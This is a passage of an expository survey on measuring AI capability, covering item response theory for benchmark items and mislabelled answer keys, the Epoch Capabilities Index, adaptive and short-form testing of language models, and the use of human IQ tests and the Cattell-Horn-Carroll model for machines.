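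To check the ranking, they used GPT-5.4 to weigh several strong models' judgements of each answer key. By this standard, 81% of the 874 items were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Of the top 200 items, excluding those without a clear answer, 95% were mislabelled. In one case, the keyed response included the claim that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Many errors came from mechanical rules for building benchmarks or from older datasets that nobody had rechecked.

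The check is somewhat circular, since a strong model judges items that strong models dispute, but dropping GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking. Most of the signal can also be obtained without IRT, as ranking items by how many of the ten most able models reject the key gave 91.5% instead of 95%. An inverted item can still have a correct key if weak models guess at random while strong ones make the same plausible mistake. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review the item.

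A model that agrees with wrong keys is suspicious. The panel included six reward models, which score responses so that developers can train other models on the scores. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it towards these benchmarks, but its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

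### Item-level data

Estimating ability this way requires responses to individual items, which published averages don't include. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release each item, each response and the test conditions along with the total score. The accompanying archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items.

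Some of the paper's analyses don't need IRT. A cruder measure of discrimination is the correlation between an item's score and the total score on all the other items. The paper reports this correlation across 66 models for 567 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. It was 0.84 for one item but close to zero or negative for others. A smaller proportion of items discriminated poorly on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, as its designers had intended, though the comparison used a different set of models.

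A more worrying result comes from a benchmark of simple deductions about which animal another animal fears. When the analysts grouped items by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the items' correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore partly reflect which animal a model tends to name, and a $\theta$ fitted to them would mix that tendency with deductive ability.

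The main objection to releasing items is that developers may train on them, deliberately or not. The paper argues that hidden test sets, controlled access and delayed release are all compatible with its proposal, and that outsiders can't investigate suspected leaks without the data. This answer is reasonable for benchmarks that are already public, but for a private test it means accepting that release should wait.

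Language models can also supply something that people can't easily give: the probability they assign to each answer option. If a model gives the correct option 0.7, a right-or-wrong record shows only a 1. Takayama and Shimizu put the 0.7 itself into the two-parameter model as a fractional response $q$. If $P$ is the probability that the model predicts, each response adds

$$-\left[q \log P + (1 - q)\log(1 - P)\right]$$

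to the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises. With $q$ equal to 0 or 1, this is the ordinary IRT criterion, so both kinds of record can go into one fit.

Simulations with 100 items started from 100 test takers whose answers were recorded as right or wrong. Adding 50 test takers whose answers were recorded as probabilities improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. When the simulations started from 100 test takers with probabilities instead, adding a few noisier right-or-wrong records made the item estimates worse at first. Both results assume that the two kinds of record have the same average for a given ability.

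Real data seem to violate that assumption. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results for 6,544 model entries from two public sources, one with probabilities and one with right-or-wrong answers. Only 22 models appeared in both, and these tended to get higher ability estimates from their right-or-wrong answers, so a common scale does not make the two procedures equivalent. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the correct option on every item has an average probability of 0.7, but its accuracy is 100% if it always picks the most probable option.

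### Whole benchmarks on one scale

Since item-level answers are often unavailable, Epoch AI applies the logistic form to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation behind its Capabilities Index. For model $m$ and benchmark $k$,

$$\text{score}(m, k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (C_m - D_k)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_k$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_k$ its slope. It is the two-parameter model with an average score in place of the probability of a right answer.

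The benefit is that models need not take the same tests. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 2, and one model scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. The model's capability is 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 1 unit apart. If a second model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, its capability is half a unit above that benchmark's difficulty. That puts it 1.5 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, so it should score about 95% there.

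Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. They fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, the fit explained 71% of the variance in scores on average. As an outside check, they compared capabilities with "time horizons", a measure of how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%.

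The public index now draws on 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI has rescaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index score of 142 got 78% on a practice version of a school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

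Progress on the index also seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho and colleagues had earlier found an acceleration starting in the same month. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so their finding is stronger evidence when combined with other measures.

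Small differences in the index mean little. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the intervals for newer models are about as wide, the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra (166) and Claude Fable 5.1 (164) doesn't show which was more capable. The ranking also depends on the domain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra separate scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167.

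Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't really one number. Their equation's errors show the Claudiness pattern again, since Claude models tended to score above its predictions on a coding benchmark and below them on one with images. Using averages also makes the result depend on how benchmarks are divided. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice, even though every model's answers were the same. Some scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses. Developers can also optimise for well-known benchmarks, which Epoch AI suspects is more common among open models.

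On a logistic curve, a score of exactly 100% would require infinite capability, so analysts may have to cap it. The choice of cap matters because 99% corresponds to a value of 4.6 for $\alpha_k(C_m - D_k)$, and 99.9% to 6.9. In 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new results depend on the treatment of perfect scores.

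### What the scale depends on

Researchers have to calibrate items, whether single questions or whole benchmarks, on a sample of models that is usually small. The expression $a^2 P(1 - P)$ also gives the information that one system's answer carries about an item's difficulty, if the system's ability and the item's discrimination are known. For an item with $a = 1.5$, 25 models with abilities close to its difficulty would fix that difficulty with a standard error of 0.27, and 100 models would halve the error to 0.13. But if the 100 are 25 models in four nearly identical versions each, the error is still about 0.27. Asking the same model again doesn't help much either, because it reduces the noise in that model's answers without adding a new test taker.

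Land and Bikel excluded models whose answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more with another model's, but they say the effective number of independent test takers is still below 114. Their method also worked less well with fewer models. The share of true errors among the top 100 items fell from 98% with all the models to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

Calibration can also go out of date. Suppose a mathematics item and a history item are equally difficult for existing models, and developers then learn to train models that are far better at mathematics. No single difficulty for the mathematics item fits both generations. If testers refit the model with the new systems included, the item becomes easier relative to the history item, and the estimates for old systems move even though none of them has answered anything new. Epoch AI warns of such shifts in its index, though it expects them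 to be slight. In the OpenEval data, too, item estimates for MMLU-Pro stayed fairly stable when the analysts left out one developer's models at a time. That is reassuring about the choice of developers, but it doesn't test what happens when a new kind of model arrives. (Whether an item works the same way in people and machines is a harder version of the same problem.)

The choice of items matters at least as much. Suppose every item has $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, and a new model performs like a system at $\theta = 2$ in mathematics and $\theta = 0$ in history. Its fitted ability is about 0.65 if half the items are mathematics, about 1.5 if nine tenths are, and about 0.1 if one tenth are. The standard error doesn't account for this dependence on the mix of subjects, since it covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of items like these.

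Anthropic computes its own version of the Capabilities Index by adding internal benchmarks to the public ones, according to AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The method is the same, but the result measures something different because the tests differ. Takayama and Shimizu state that "ability" in their model means performance within a particular benchmark and testing procedure, and they caution against reading it as general intelligence.

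## Tests that adapt to the test taker

An item is most informative when its difficulty matches the test taker's ability, so giving everyone the same items wastes many of them. An *adaptive test* chooses the next item based on the answers so far. Educational testers have long used computers to do this. Researchers now give adaptive tests to language models, mostly to save money, since a developer may want to test every version of a model that it saves during training.

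### The procedure

The testers first need an *item bank*, a stock of items whose difficulty and discrimination they have already estimated from other test takers' answers. The test then runs as a loop:

1. Start from a provisional ability, usually 0, the average of the calibration sample.
2. Pick the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
3. Give the item and record the answer.
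4. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far, with the item parameters held fixed.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise go back to step 2.

(Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's universal test chooses its environments in a similar way.)

Suppose a bank has several items at every tenth of a unit of difficulty from −3 to 3, all with a discrimination of 1.5. The most informative item is then simply the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate. Before the first answer, the testers assume that the system comes from a population with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This assumption counts as one unit of information, and it keeps the estimate finite while all the answers are right. The most probable ability is the solution of

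$$\theta = \sum_j 1.5\,(u_j - P_j),$$

where $u_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $P_j$ is the probability of a right answer at $\theta$. If the system gets the first item right, the solution is 0.49, because $P$ is 0.675 at that ability and $1.5 \times 0.325 \approx 0.49$. The item's information there is also about 0.49, so the standard error is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.49} \approx 0.82$. The next item has a difficulty of 0.5, and the test might continue like this:

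| Item | Difficulty | Answer | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0 | Right | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Right | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Wrong | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The wrong answers lower the estimate, but the standard error falls after every answer. Reducing it to 0.3 takes roughly 18 well-matched items, compared with about 42 picked at random from the bank. If every item had a discrimination of 3, it would take about 5 well-matched items or 20 random ones, so adaptive selection helps more when items discriminate sharply.

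A test can stop after a fixed number of items, which measures some systems more precisely than others, or at a fixed standard error, which measures all systems with the same precision but takes more items for some. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the second rule to test a model at different stages of its training, stopping once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. The test needed around 20 items early in training and over 80 midway.

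### Comparing systems that saw different items

A second system gives the opposite answers: wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right. Its items have difficulties of 0, −0.5, −0.9, −0.6 and −0.8, and its final estimate is −0.62, with the same standard error. The two systems share only the first item. Their percentages of correct answers, 60% and 40%, are of little use for comparing them, because the procedure steers every test taker towards items that the test taker gets right about half the time. The estimates are comparable because the difficulties are on a single scale.

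That comparison depends on all the assumptions of the response model, and more heavily than a comparison on a fixed test does. The item difficulties must be accurate, and each item must be equally difficult for both systems at a given ability. A single ability must account for the answers, which must otherwise be independent. If the second system's items covered a topic that its developer had neglected, its ability estimate would be too low, whereas on a fixed test both systems would at least have faced that topic.

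Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, tested how well such comparisons work. For each dataset, they drew 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each and used them to score a model that they had left out of the calibration. The IRT estimates were consistent with the model's ability on the full dataset, while the average scores often deviated a lot. This supports the common scale for subsets that differ in difficulty, but it is weaker evidence for subsets that differ in subject.

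### Fixed short forms

An alternative to adaptive testing that takes fewer resources is a *short form*, a fixed subset of a benchmark that every model takes. tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) sorts similar items into clusters, keeps one item per cluster and weights its result by the cluster's size. If the clusters contain 500, 300 and 200 items and a model answers the items from the first and third correctly, its weighted score is 70%. The full method combines this score with IRT predictions for the items it left out. metabench (Kipnis and colleagues, 2025) divides the range of abilities into bins and keeps the most informative item for each.

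Choosing items carefully may matter less than these designs suggest. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample of items and fitting a regression to predict the rest beat most of the methods. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that regression helped too: they improved existing short forms by using it to replace only the final scoring step. They got better results still by choosing items that predict the total score without duplicating one another, except when they had past results from very few models.

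A short form is practical because testers can send all the items at once and everyone can see what it contains. But it has to cover the whole range of ability, so only a few of its items are near any one model's level.

### Adaptive tests of language models

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated a separate two-parameter scale for each of six benchmarks, using 102 models. They then followed six other models through training, with 61 to 94 saved versions of each. One measure was how much a model's score varied from one version to the next. With 100 items per benchmark, this variation was 19.8 for accuracy on random items, 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.1 for the adaptive test. The tinyBenchmarks result matches an earlier complaint that IRT makes scores noisier. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this noise to using IRT without adaptive selection. Their ablation supports this, because IRT scores from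 random items still varied by 17.8.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, tested finished models instead, using a system called ATLAS. For each of five benchmarks, they calibrated a three-parameter item response model on between 3,467 and 4,680 language models, then tried the procedure on several hundred others. Each test stopped when the standard error reached a threshold, subject to a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. The table gives the average error at a threshold of 0.1, in units of ability, measured against an estimate from the whole item bank, with the number of items in brackets.

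| Benchmark | Bank | ATLAS | tinyBenchmarks | metabench | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.157 (41) | 0.198 (97) | 0.514 (93) | 0.240 (100) |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.064 (48) | 0.145 (97) | 0.084 (154) | 0.103 (100) |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.155 (70) | 0.204 (100) | 0.152 (133) | 0.167 (100) |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.150 (70) | 0.164 (100) | 0.103 (237) | 0.150 (100) |
| ARC | 839 | 0.084 (89) | 0.172 (99) | 0.134 (145) | 0.183 (100) |

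ATLAS used 1% to 11% of the items in each bank. Its advantage is clear on three benchmarks and modest on WinoGrande. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it did only as well as 100 random items, but used 30 fewer.

The errors also suggest that the standard error used in the stopping rule can be too low. If the true standard error were 0.1, the average absolute error should be about 0.08. It was close to that on TruthfulQA and ARC but nearly twice as large on the other three. On HellaSwag, most of the excess came from using a different estimation method for the whole bank, and the error fell to 0.087 when the methods matched. On WinoGrande and GSM8K, it stayed near 0.14. One possible reason is that the procedure favors items with high estimated discrimination, which will include some whose discrimination was overestimated by chance during calibration. If an item's discrimination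 is really 1.5 but the bank lists it as 2, the item is counted as providing up to 1.0 units of information when it provides about 0.56. If every item in a test were like this, the true standard error would be a third larger than the reported one.

Many tasks don't have right or wrong answers. A summary, for example, may get a score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to a reference text. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) keeps the logistic curve but uses it to predict the average score $\mu$, with a variance of $k\mu(1-\mu)$, where $k$ measures how noisy the scores are. An item's information is then roughly $\mu(1-\mu)/k$, which is again largest in the middle of the curve.

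They also changed the stopping rule, because people who compare models often want only a ranking. Their procedure keeps testing two neighbours in the ranking until it is confident which is better. Let $d$ be the gap between their ability estimates, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two standard errors. The model with the higher estimate is really the better one with probability $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

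$$z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}.$$

For the two invented systems above, $z$ is $1.24/0.74 \approx 1.7$ and the probability is about 95%. Testing would continue, because the rule corresponds to a two-sided 95% interval and so requires a probability of 97.5%. If the budget runs out first, the comparison can be recorded as a tie.

Balkır and colleagues tested 21 models on five datasets. In each round, they calibrated on 17 models and ranked the other four with about 2% of the items. The adaptive test's agreement with the full ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, averaged 0.75, so about 87% of pairs were in the right order. Random items averaged 0.62, and a fixed set of highly discriminating items averaged 0.71. The fixed set and the adaptive test each did best on four of the nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. When the ranked models came from families absent from the calibration,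 however, the fixed set's average fell to 0.63, while the adaptive test's was 0.76. On one dataset, the fixed set put these models in roughly reverse order.

Of the orderings that the adaptive test reported with confidence, 99% were correct. But it classed 51% of pairs as ties, while the full data supported ties for only 26%. The 2% figure also excludes the work of calibration, so the test gives a net saving only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset.

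According to Takayama and Shimizu, *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied adaptive tests of medical knowledge using simulations and 38 models.

### Building the bank and protecting it

Calibration requires many models to answer every new item, so Truong and colleagues tried to predict an item's difficulty from its text instead. A language model converts the text into 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula, fitted on items of known difficulty, turns these into a predicted difficulty. Across 22 datasets with 172 models and 217,268 questions, the predicted difficulties accounted for models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way.

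In a simulation with 200 test takers, adaptive selection needed 53% fewer questions than random selection on average, and up to 86% fewer, for the same reliability. Simulated test takers are a favourable case because they are built to fit the response model. On one safety benchmark, 31 questions from a bank of 5,236 were enough to reach the target reliability, but a small bank did not reach it with the same number of questions because it soon ran out of questions of the right difficulty.

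To fill such gaps, Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. The questions came within about 0.15 units of the target on average, but the predictor that estimated their difficulty had also guided the training. In a more independent check on eight models that had played no part in the calibration, the models' abilities on generated and original questions correlated at 0.81. This is encouraging, but eight models is a very small sample.

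A large bank also limits how often each item appears. An adaptive test favours the most informative items, and if these recur too often, developers can train on them. The first item is the easiest to predict, because a test that starts every model at an ability estimate of 0 gives them all the same one. From the second item on, ATLAS picks at random among the five most informative. Two models then shared between 11% and 24% of their items, whereas on a short form they share all of them. Balkır and colleagues also recommend recalibrating the bank periodically. These safeguards don't help if developers have already trained on the whole bank, as they may have with any public benchmark.

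### New and stronger systems

Item difficulties can change as developers learn to train models differently. Li and colleagues measured this effect by calibrating ARC, a set of science questions, on 2,998 models from before May 2024 and testing it on 322 later ones. The average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126. It rose only to 0.091 when they instead left a family of 321 models with an unusual architecture out of the calibration. A calibrated item bank therefore seems to transfer fairly well between kinds of model but to become noticeably less accurate for newer ones.

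The obvious remedy is to recalibrate, but refitting all past answers at every update can exceed a computer's memory. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues at the language-learning company Duolingo calibrate each period separately and then combine the results, so updates need less computing. The method still requires a steady supply of answers from new test takers, which is easier to get from language learners than from frontier models.

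Systems stronger than any in the calibration sample are a harder problem. The hardest items in our invented bank have a difficulty of 3, so a system at $\theta = 5$ would get 95% of them right. Measuring it would take more than five times as many items as measuring a system well matched to the items with the same precision. A bank may also fail to order its hardest items correctly because, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, all the items that no calibration model solved get essentially the same maximum difficulty.

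Short forms do badly here too. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using their short form on models much better or worse than the models used to build it, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmark prediction "fails just when it is most needed". An adaptive test can at least move to its hardest items, and its standard error will show if even those are too easy.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose extending the scale when this happens. Their method searches for new items that the strong model passes about half the time, for instance by adding constraints to a writing task. A reference panel of nine weaker or comparable models then attempts each new item 40 times to place it on the existing scale. This works only for items that the panel sometimes passes. On their one-parameter scale, a panel member whose ability is two units below the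 new item's difficulty would pass about 5 times in 40. A member four units below would pass less than once on average, which is too few to estimate the item's difficulty well.

### Related items and uneven systems

The standard error assumes that items are independent once ability is taken into account. Li and colleagues checked this by removing the effect of ability from the answers and correlating what remained. Depending on the benchmark, between 0.2% and 2.1% of item pairs exceeded a common threshold for dependence. That share is small, but an adaptive test may pick related items together because items from the same template tend to be similarly difficult. Testers can prevent this by allowing only one item from each cluster of related items. The LessWrong post *Enough is enough* describes another option, which is to multiply the total information by a factor that allows for the overlap.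 A factor of 0.5 would make the standard error 41% larger.

Adaptive selection also makes an uneven ability profile harder to measure, because a system's answers can change which subject it is tested on. Suppose that every item above difficulty 1 in our bank is mathematics and every easier one is history, and that a system has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0.7 in history. The test starts with history items. The system has an 18% chance of getting the first three right, which would put its estimated ability at 1.2. It would then get mathematics items, do well on them and probably finish near 2. If its estimate stays below 1, it keeps getting history items and finishes near 0.7. The same system can therefore receive two very different scores, each with a small standard error.

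One reply is content balancing, which fixes the share of items from each subject. The score then has a stable meaning, though it still averages over the unevenness. The other is to estimate a separate ability for each subject, but this loses much of the reduction in test length. When Li and colleagues treated the subjects of MMLU separately, the test used 100 of the 113 anatomy items at the strictest threshold and about 20 at the loosest. The average error rose from 0.099 at the strictest threshold to 0.235 at the loosest.

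### Precision without validity

Adaptive selection makes a measurement more precise but does not change its construct validity. Hofmann and colleagues report a gain in what they call validity, meaning how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same capability. With 10 items, the average error in rank was 20.0 for accuracy on random items, 14.1 for IRT scores on random items and 10.1 for the adaptive test. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3. Adaptive selection thus reduced the error by 4.0 ranks on the short test and 0.1 on the long one, as one would expect if it only reduces noise.

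Adaptive selection does help to avoid questions with wrong answer keys, because they usually discriminate poorly. On MMLU, 100-item tests contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions when the items were chosen at random, and 0.01 when they were chosen adaptively. But the procedure identifies bad items by their disagreement with the rest of the bank, so it can't detect a fault that the whole bank shares. On a history exam in tiny print, for example, it would pick the questions that best separated test takers with good eyesight from those with bad.

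Truong and colleagues suggest that the ability they estimate may reflect how well a model fits the internet text it was trained on, and that an item's difficulty may reflect how far it is from that text. If so, a more precise ability estimate would just measure familiarity with that text more precisely. Balkır and colleagues state that their method aims only to recover the ranking a full benchmark would give, and they treat the question of whether the benchmark reflects models' true capabilities as separate.

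## Human intelligence tests given to machines

Psychologists have gathered a century of evidence about what IQ scores mean in people, and much of it would be useful if the same tests worked on machines. Researchers wrote programs to solve IQ-test questions as early as the 1960s. Machines' scores are hard to interpret, though, because a machine can reach the right answer by a method no person would use.

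### A program with an average IQ

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, gave twelve IQ tests to a program of only about 960 lines. It searched each question for keywords. For instance, if it found "what", "sequence" and a row of digits, it treated the question as a number series and checked it against a few familiar patterns, such as a constant difference or a constant ratio. For 7, 10, 13, 16 it would find a difference of 3 and answer 19. For word puzzles it searched a word list. Given "wi..nt", it looked for two letters that complete one word and begin another, such as "re", which makes "wire" and "rent".

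Someone had to retype most of the questions in a format the program could read, and it had no method for number matrices, codes or odd-one-out questions. It couldn't process picture questions, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from guessing, which is a fifth of a point for a question with five options.

| Source of the test | Tests | IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 1 | 108 |
| Eysenck | 8 | 95 to 112.5 (average 105.5) |
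| Testedich.de | 1 | 84 |
| Test from Norway | 1 | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 1 | 59 |

Sanghi and Dowe's program averaged 96 over the twelve tests, close to the human average of 100. But eight of the tests were by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and suited the program well. If each of the five sources counts once, the average falls to 83. The best and worst scores were 53.5 points apart, more than three and a half standard deviations. Sanghi and Dowe wrote that a program should ideally not be so test-specific. They found that it did well on mathematics and patterns and badly on general knowledge and language.

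The program is very nearly Hernández-Orallo's "big switch", with a ready-made solution for each type of question. Sanghi and Dowe think it succeeded because giving an IQ test takes little intelligence. The examiner asks a fixed list of questions with known answers, whereas the judge in a Turing test can follow up on the machine's answers.

### Detterman's challenge and the reply

In 2011, Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers with a proposal for experts to write a new battery of IQ tests, which would have made the questions less predictable. Programmers could see the types of test in advance at the first level but not at the second, and Detterman held that only a machine that passed the second level "could be said to be truly intelligent".

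Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, agreed that IQ tests are a better guide to progress in AI than chess or quiz shows. They nevertheless rejected the challenge, for these reasons:

1. A program can get ordinary IQ scores without being intelligent. The 960-line program did so, and it was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.
2. Experts could write items that this program fails, but programmers would improve it and the experts would have to write new ones. The same thing happens with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out. Items chosen because machines fail them separate people from current machines, which is no reason to think that they measure intelligence.
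3. IQ tests take for granted a great deal that almost all people share. Even among humans, as Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, points out, psychologists need different versions for children of different ages. Testers can assume far less about an unknown machine.
4. Psychologists work out an item's difficulty and its loading on the general factor from a population of test takers. Machines form no such population, and a programmer could write one that solves the hard items and fails the easy ones.
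5. Loadings found in people don't carry over to machines. Completing a series has a high loading in people, yet a simple program can do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a low loading, yet it defeated the machines of the time.

They concluded that testers should derive an item's difficulty from theory before anyone takes the test, and proposed doing so with a measure related to program length.

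The first premise counts less against Detterman's second level than it seems to. The program could pass individual tests it had never seen, but Sanghi had studied the usual question types beforehand, and Sanghi and Dowe admit that it would fail a test with unfamiliar ones. The fourth premise is also somewhat weaker now that testers can estimate item difficulties from thousands of language models, although many of those models are near-copies of one another. The second premise still applies. For example, Kelly and colleagues built their test of easy tasks from items that at least one model had already got wrong. The fifth premise matters most here because, if it is true, a condition required for any comparison between people and machines is not met.

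### Measurement invariance

The condition is *measurement invariance*. Test takers of equal ability must have the same response probabilities whatever group they belong to:

$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{ability}, \text{group}) = P(\text{response} \mid \text{ability}).$$

The equation allows one group to do worse than another on an item, as long as a difference in ability explains the gap. When the equation fails for a particular item, psychologists call this *differential item functioning*.

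Suppose a test has some items on word meanings and some on mentally rotating shapes, and that for people every item has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0. For language models, the word items behave as if their difficulty were −1, because the models have read so much, and the rotation items as if theirs were 1. A person with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering any item correctly, while a model with the same ability has an 82% chance on a word item and an 18% chance on a rotation item.

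If the test has 20 word items and 20 rotation items, the person and the model both have an expected total of 20, so the total does not reveal that anything is wrong. With 30 word items and 10 rotation items, the person's expected total is still 20, but the model's is about 26. Testers who used the human item parameters would estimate the model's ability at 0.44. On a scale where people have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that is an IQ of 107 instead of 100. With 10 word items and 30 rotation items, the model's estimated IQ would be 93.

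To detect such items, analysts compare members of the two groups who did equally well on the rest of the test. This works when most of the other items are fair, which is plausible when comparing people from two countries. For people and language models, nobody knows which items could serve as the fair ones. If every item were one unit easier for models because they had been trained on similar questions, no analysis of right and wrong answers could distinguish those models from ones with one more unit of ability.

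Evidence from outside the test is therefore necessary, but there is little of it yet. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes a study by Jung and colleagues (2026) that ranked language models by their scores on human psychometric instruments and then by their behaviour on matched tasks. The scores were moderately reliable when the wording of items and prompts changed, but the two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. So an instrument made for people can give models fairly stable scores and still rank them wrongly. Sexism and racism are attitudes, however, so the result may not extend to ability tests, whose items have right answers.

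It is also doubtful whether abilities have the same structure in AI models as in people. Ilić and Gignac's planned statistical model, based on four human abilities, failed, and Krakauer's largest dimension shrank among later AI models, though the samples were tiny. Both studies used AI benchmarks, so neither directly shows how AI models' scores on a battery of human tests would be structured.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

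Psychologists most often describe the structure of human intelligence with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the model's three levels from a review by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. The top level is the general factor. The middle level has 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving new problems), comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned), short-term memory, visual processing, smell and touch. The bottom level has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, which is part of fluid reasoning and is used to complete a number series.

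*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which McGrew co-authored, turned this model into a test for machines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The test leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and divides the rest into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each. A system that scored 100% would count as AGI.

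| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Update a short list of digits | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
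| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid made-up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower skills. In reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs 2 each, and planning and adapting to feedback 1 each. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation. No domain can contribute more than 10 points, and GPT-5 already scored 10 in mathematics, so a model that could also prove new theorems would score no higher there.

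Hendrycks and colleagues argue that models use some strengths to compensate for weaknesses, which they call "capability contortions". For instance, a model with no lasting memory can keep a whole conversation or codebase in its input, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. The zero for memory storage reflects this view, since neither workaround lets the model keep learning from experience over days or weeks.

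The definition describes tasks rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, and people do the grading themselves, using the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but two graders can reach different totals for the same system. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% does not show how later models would do.

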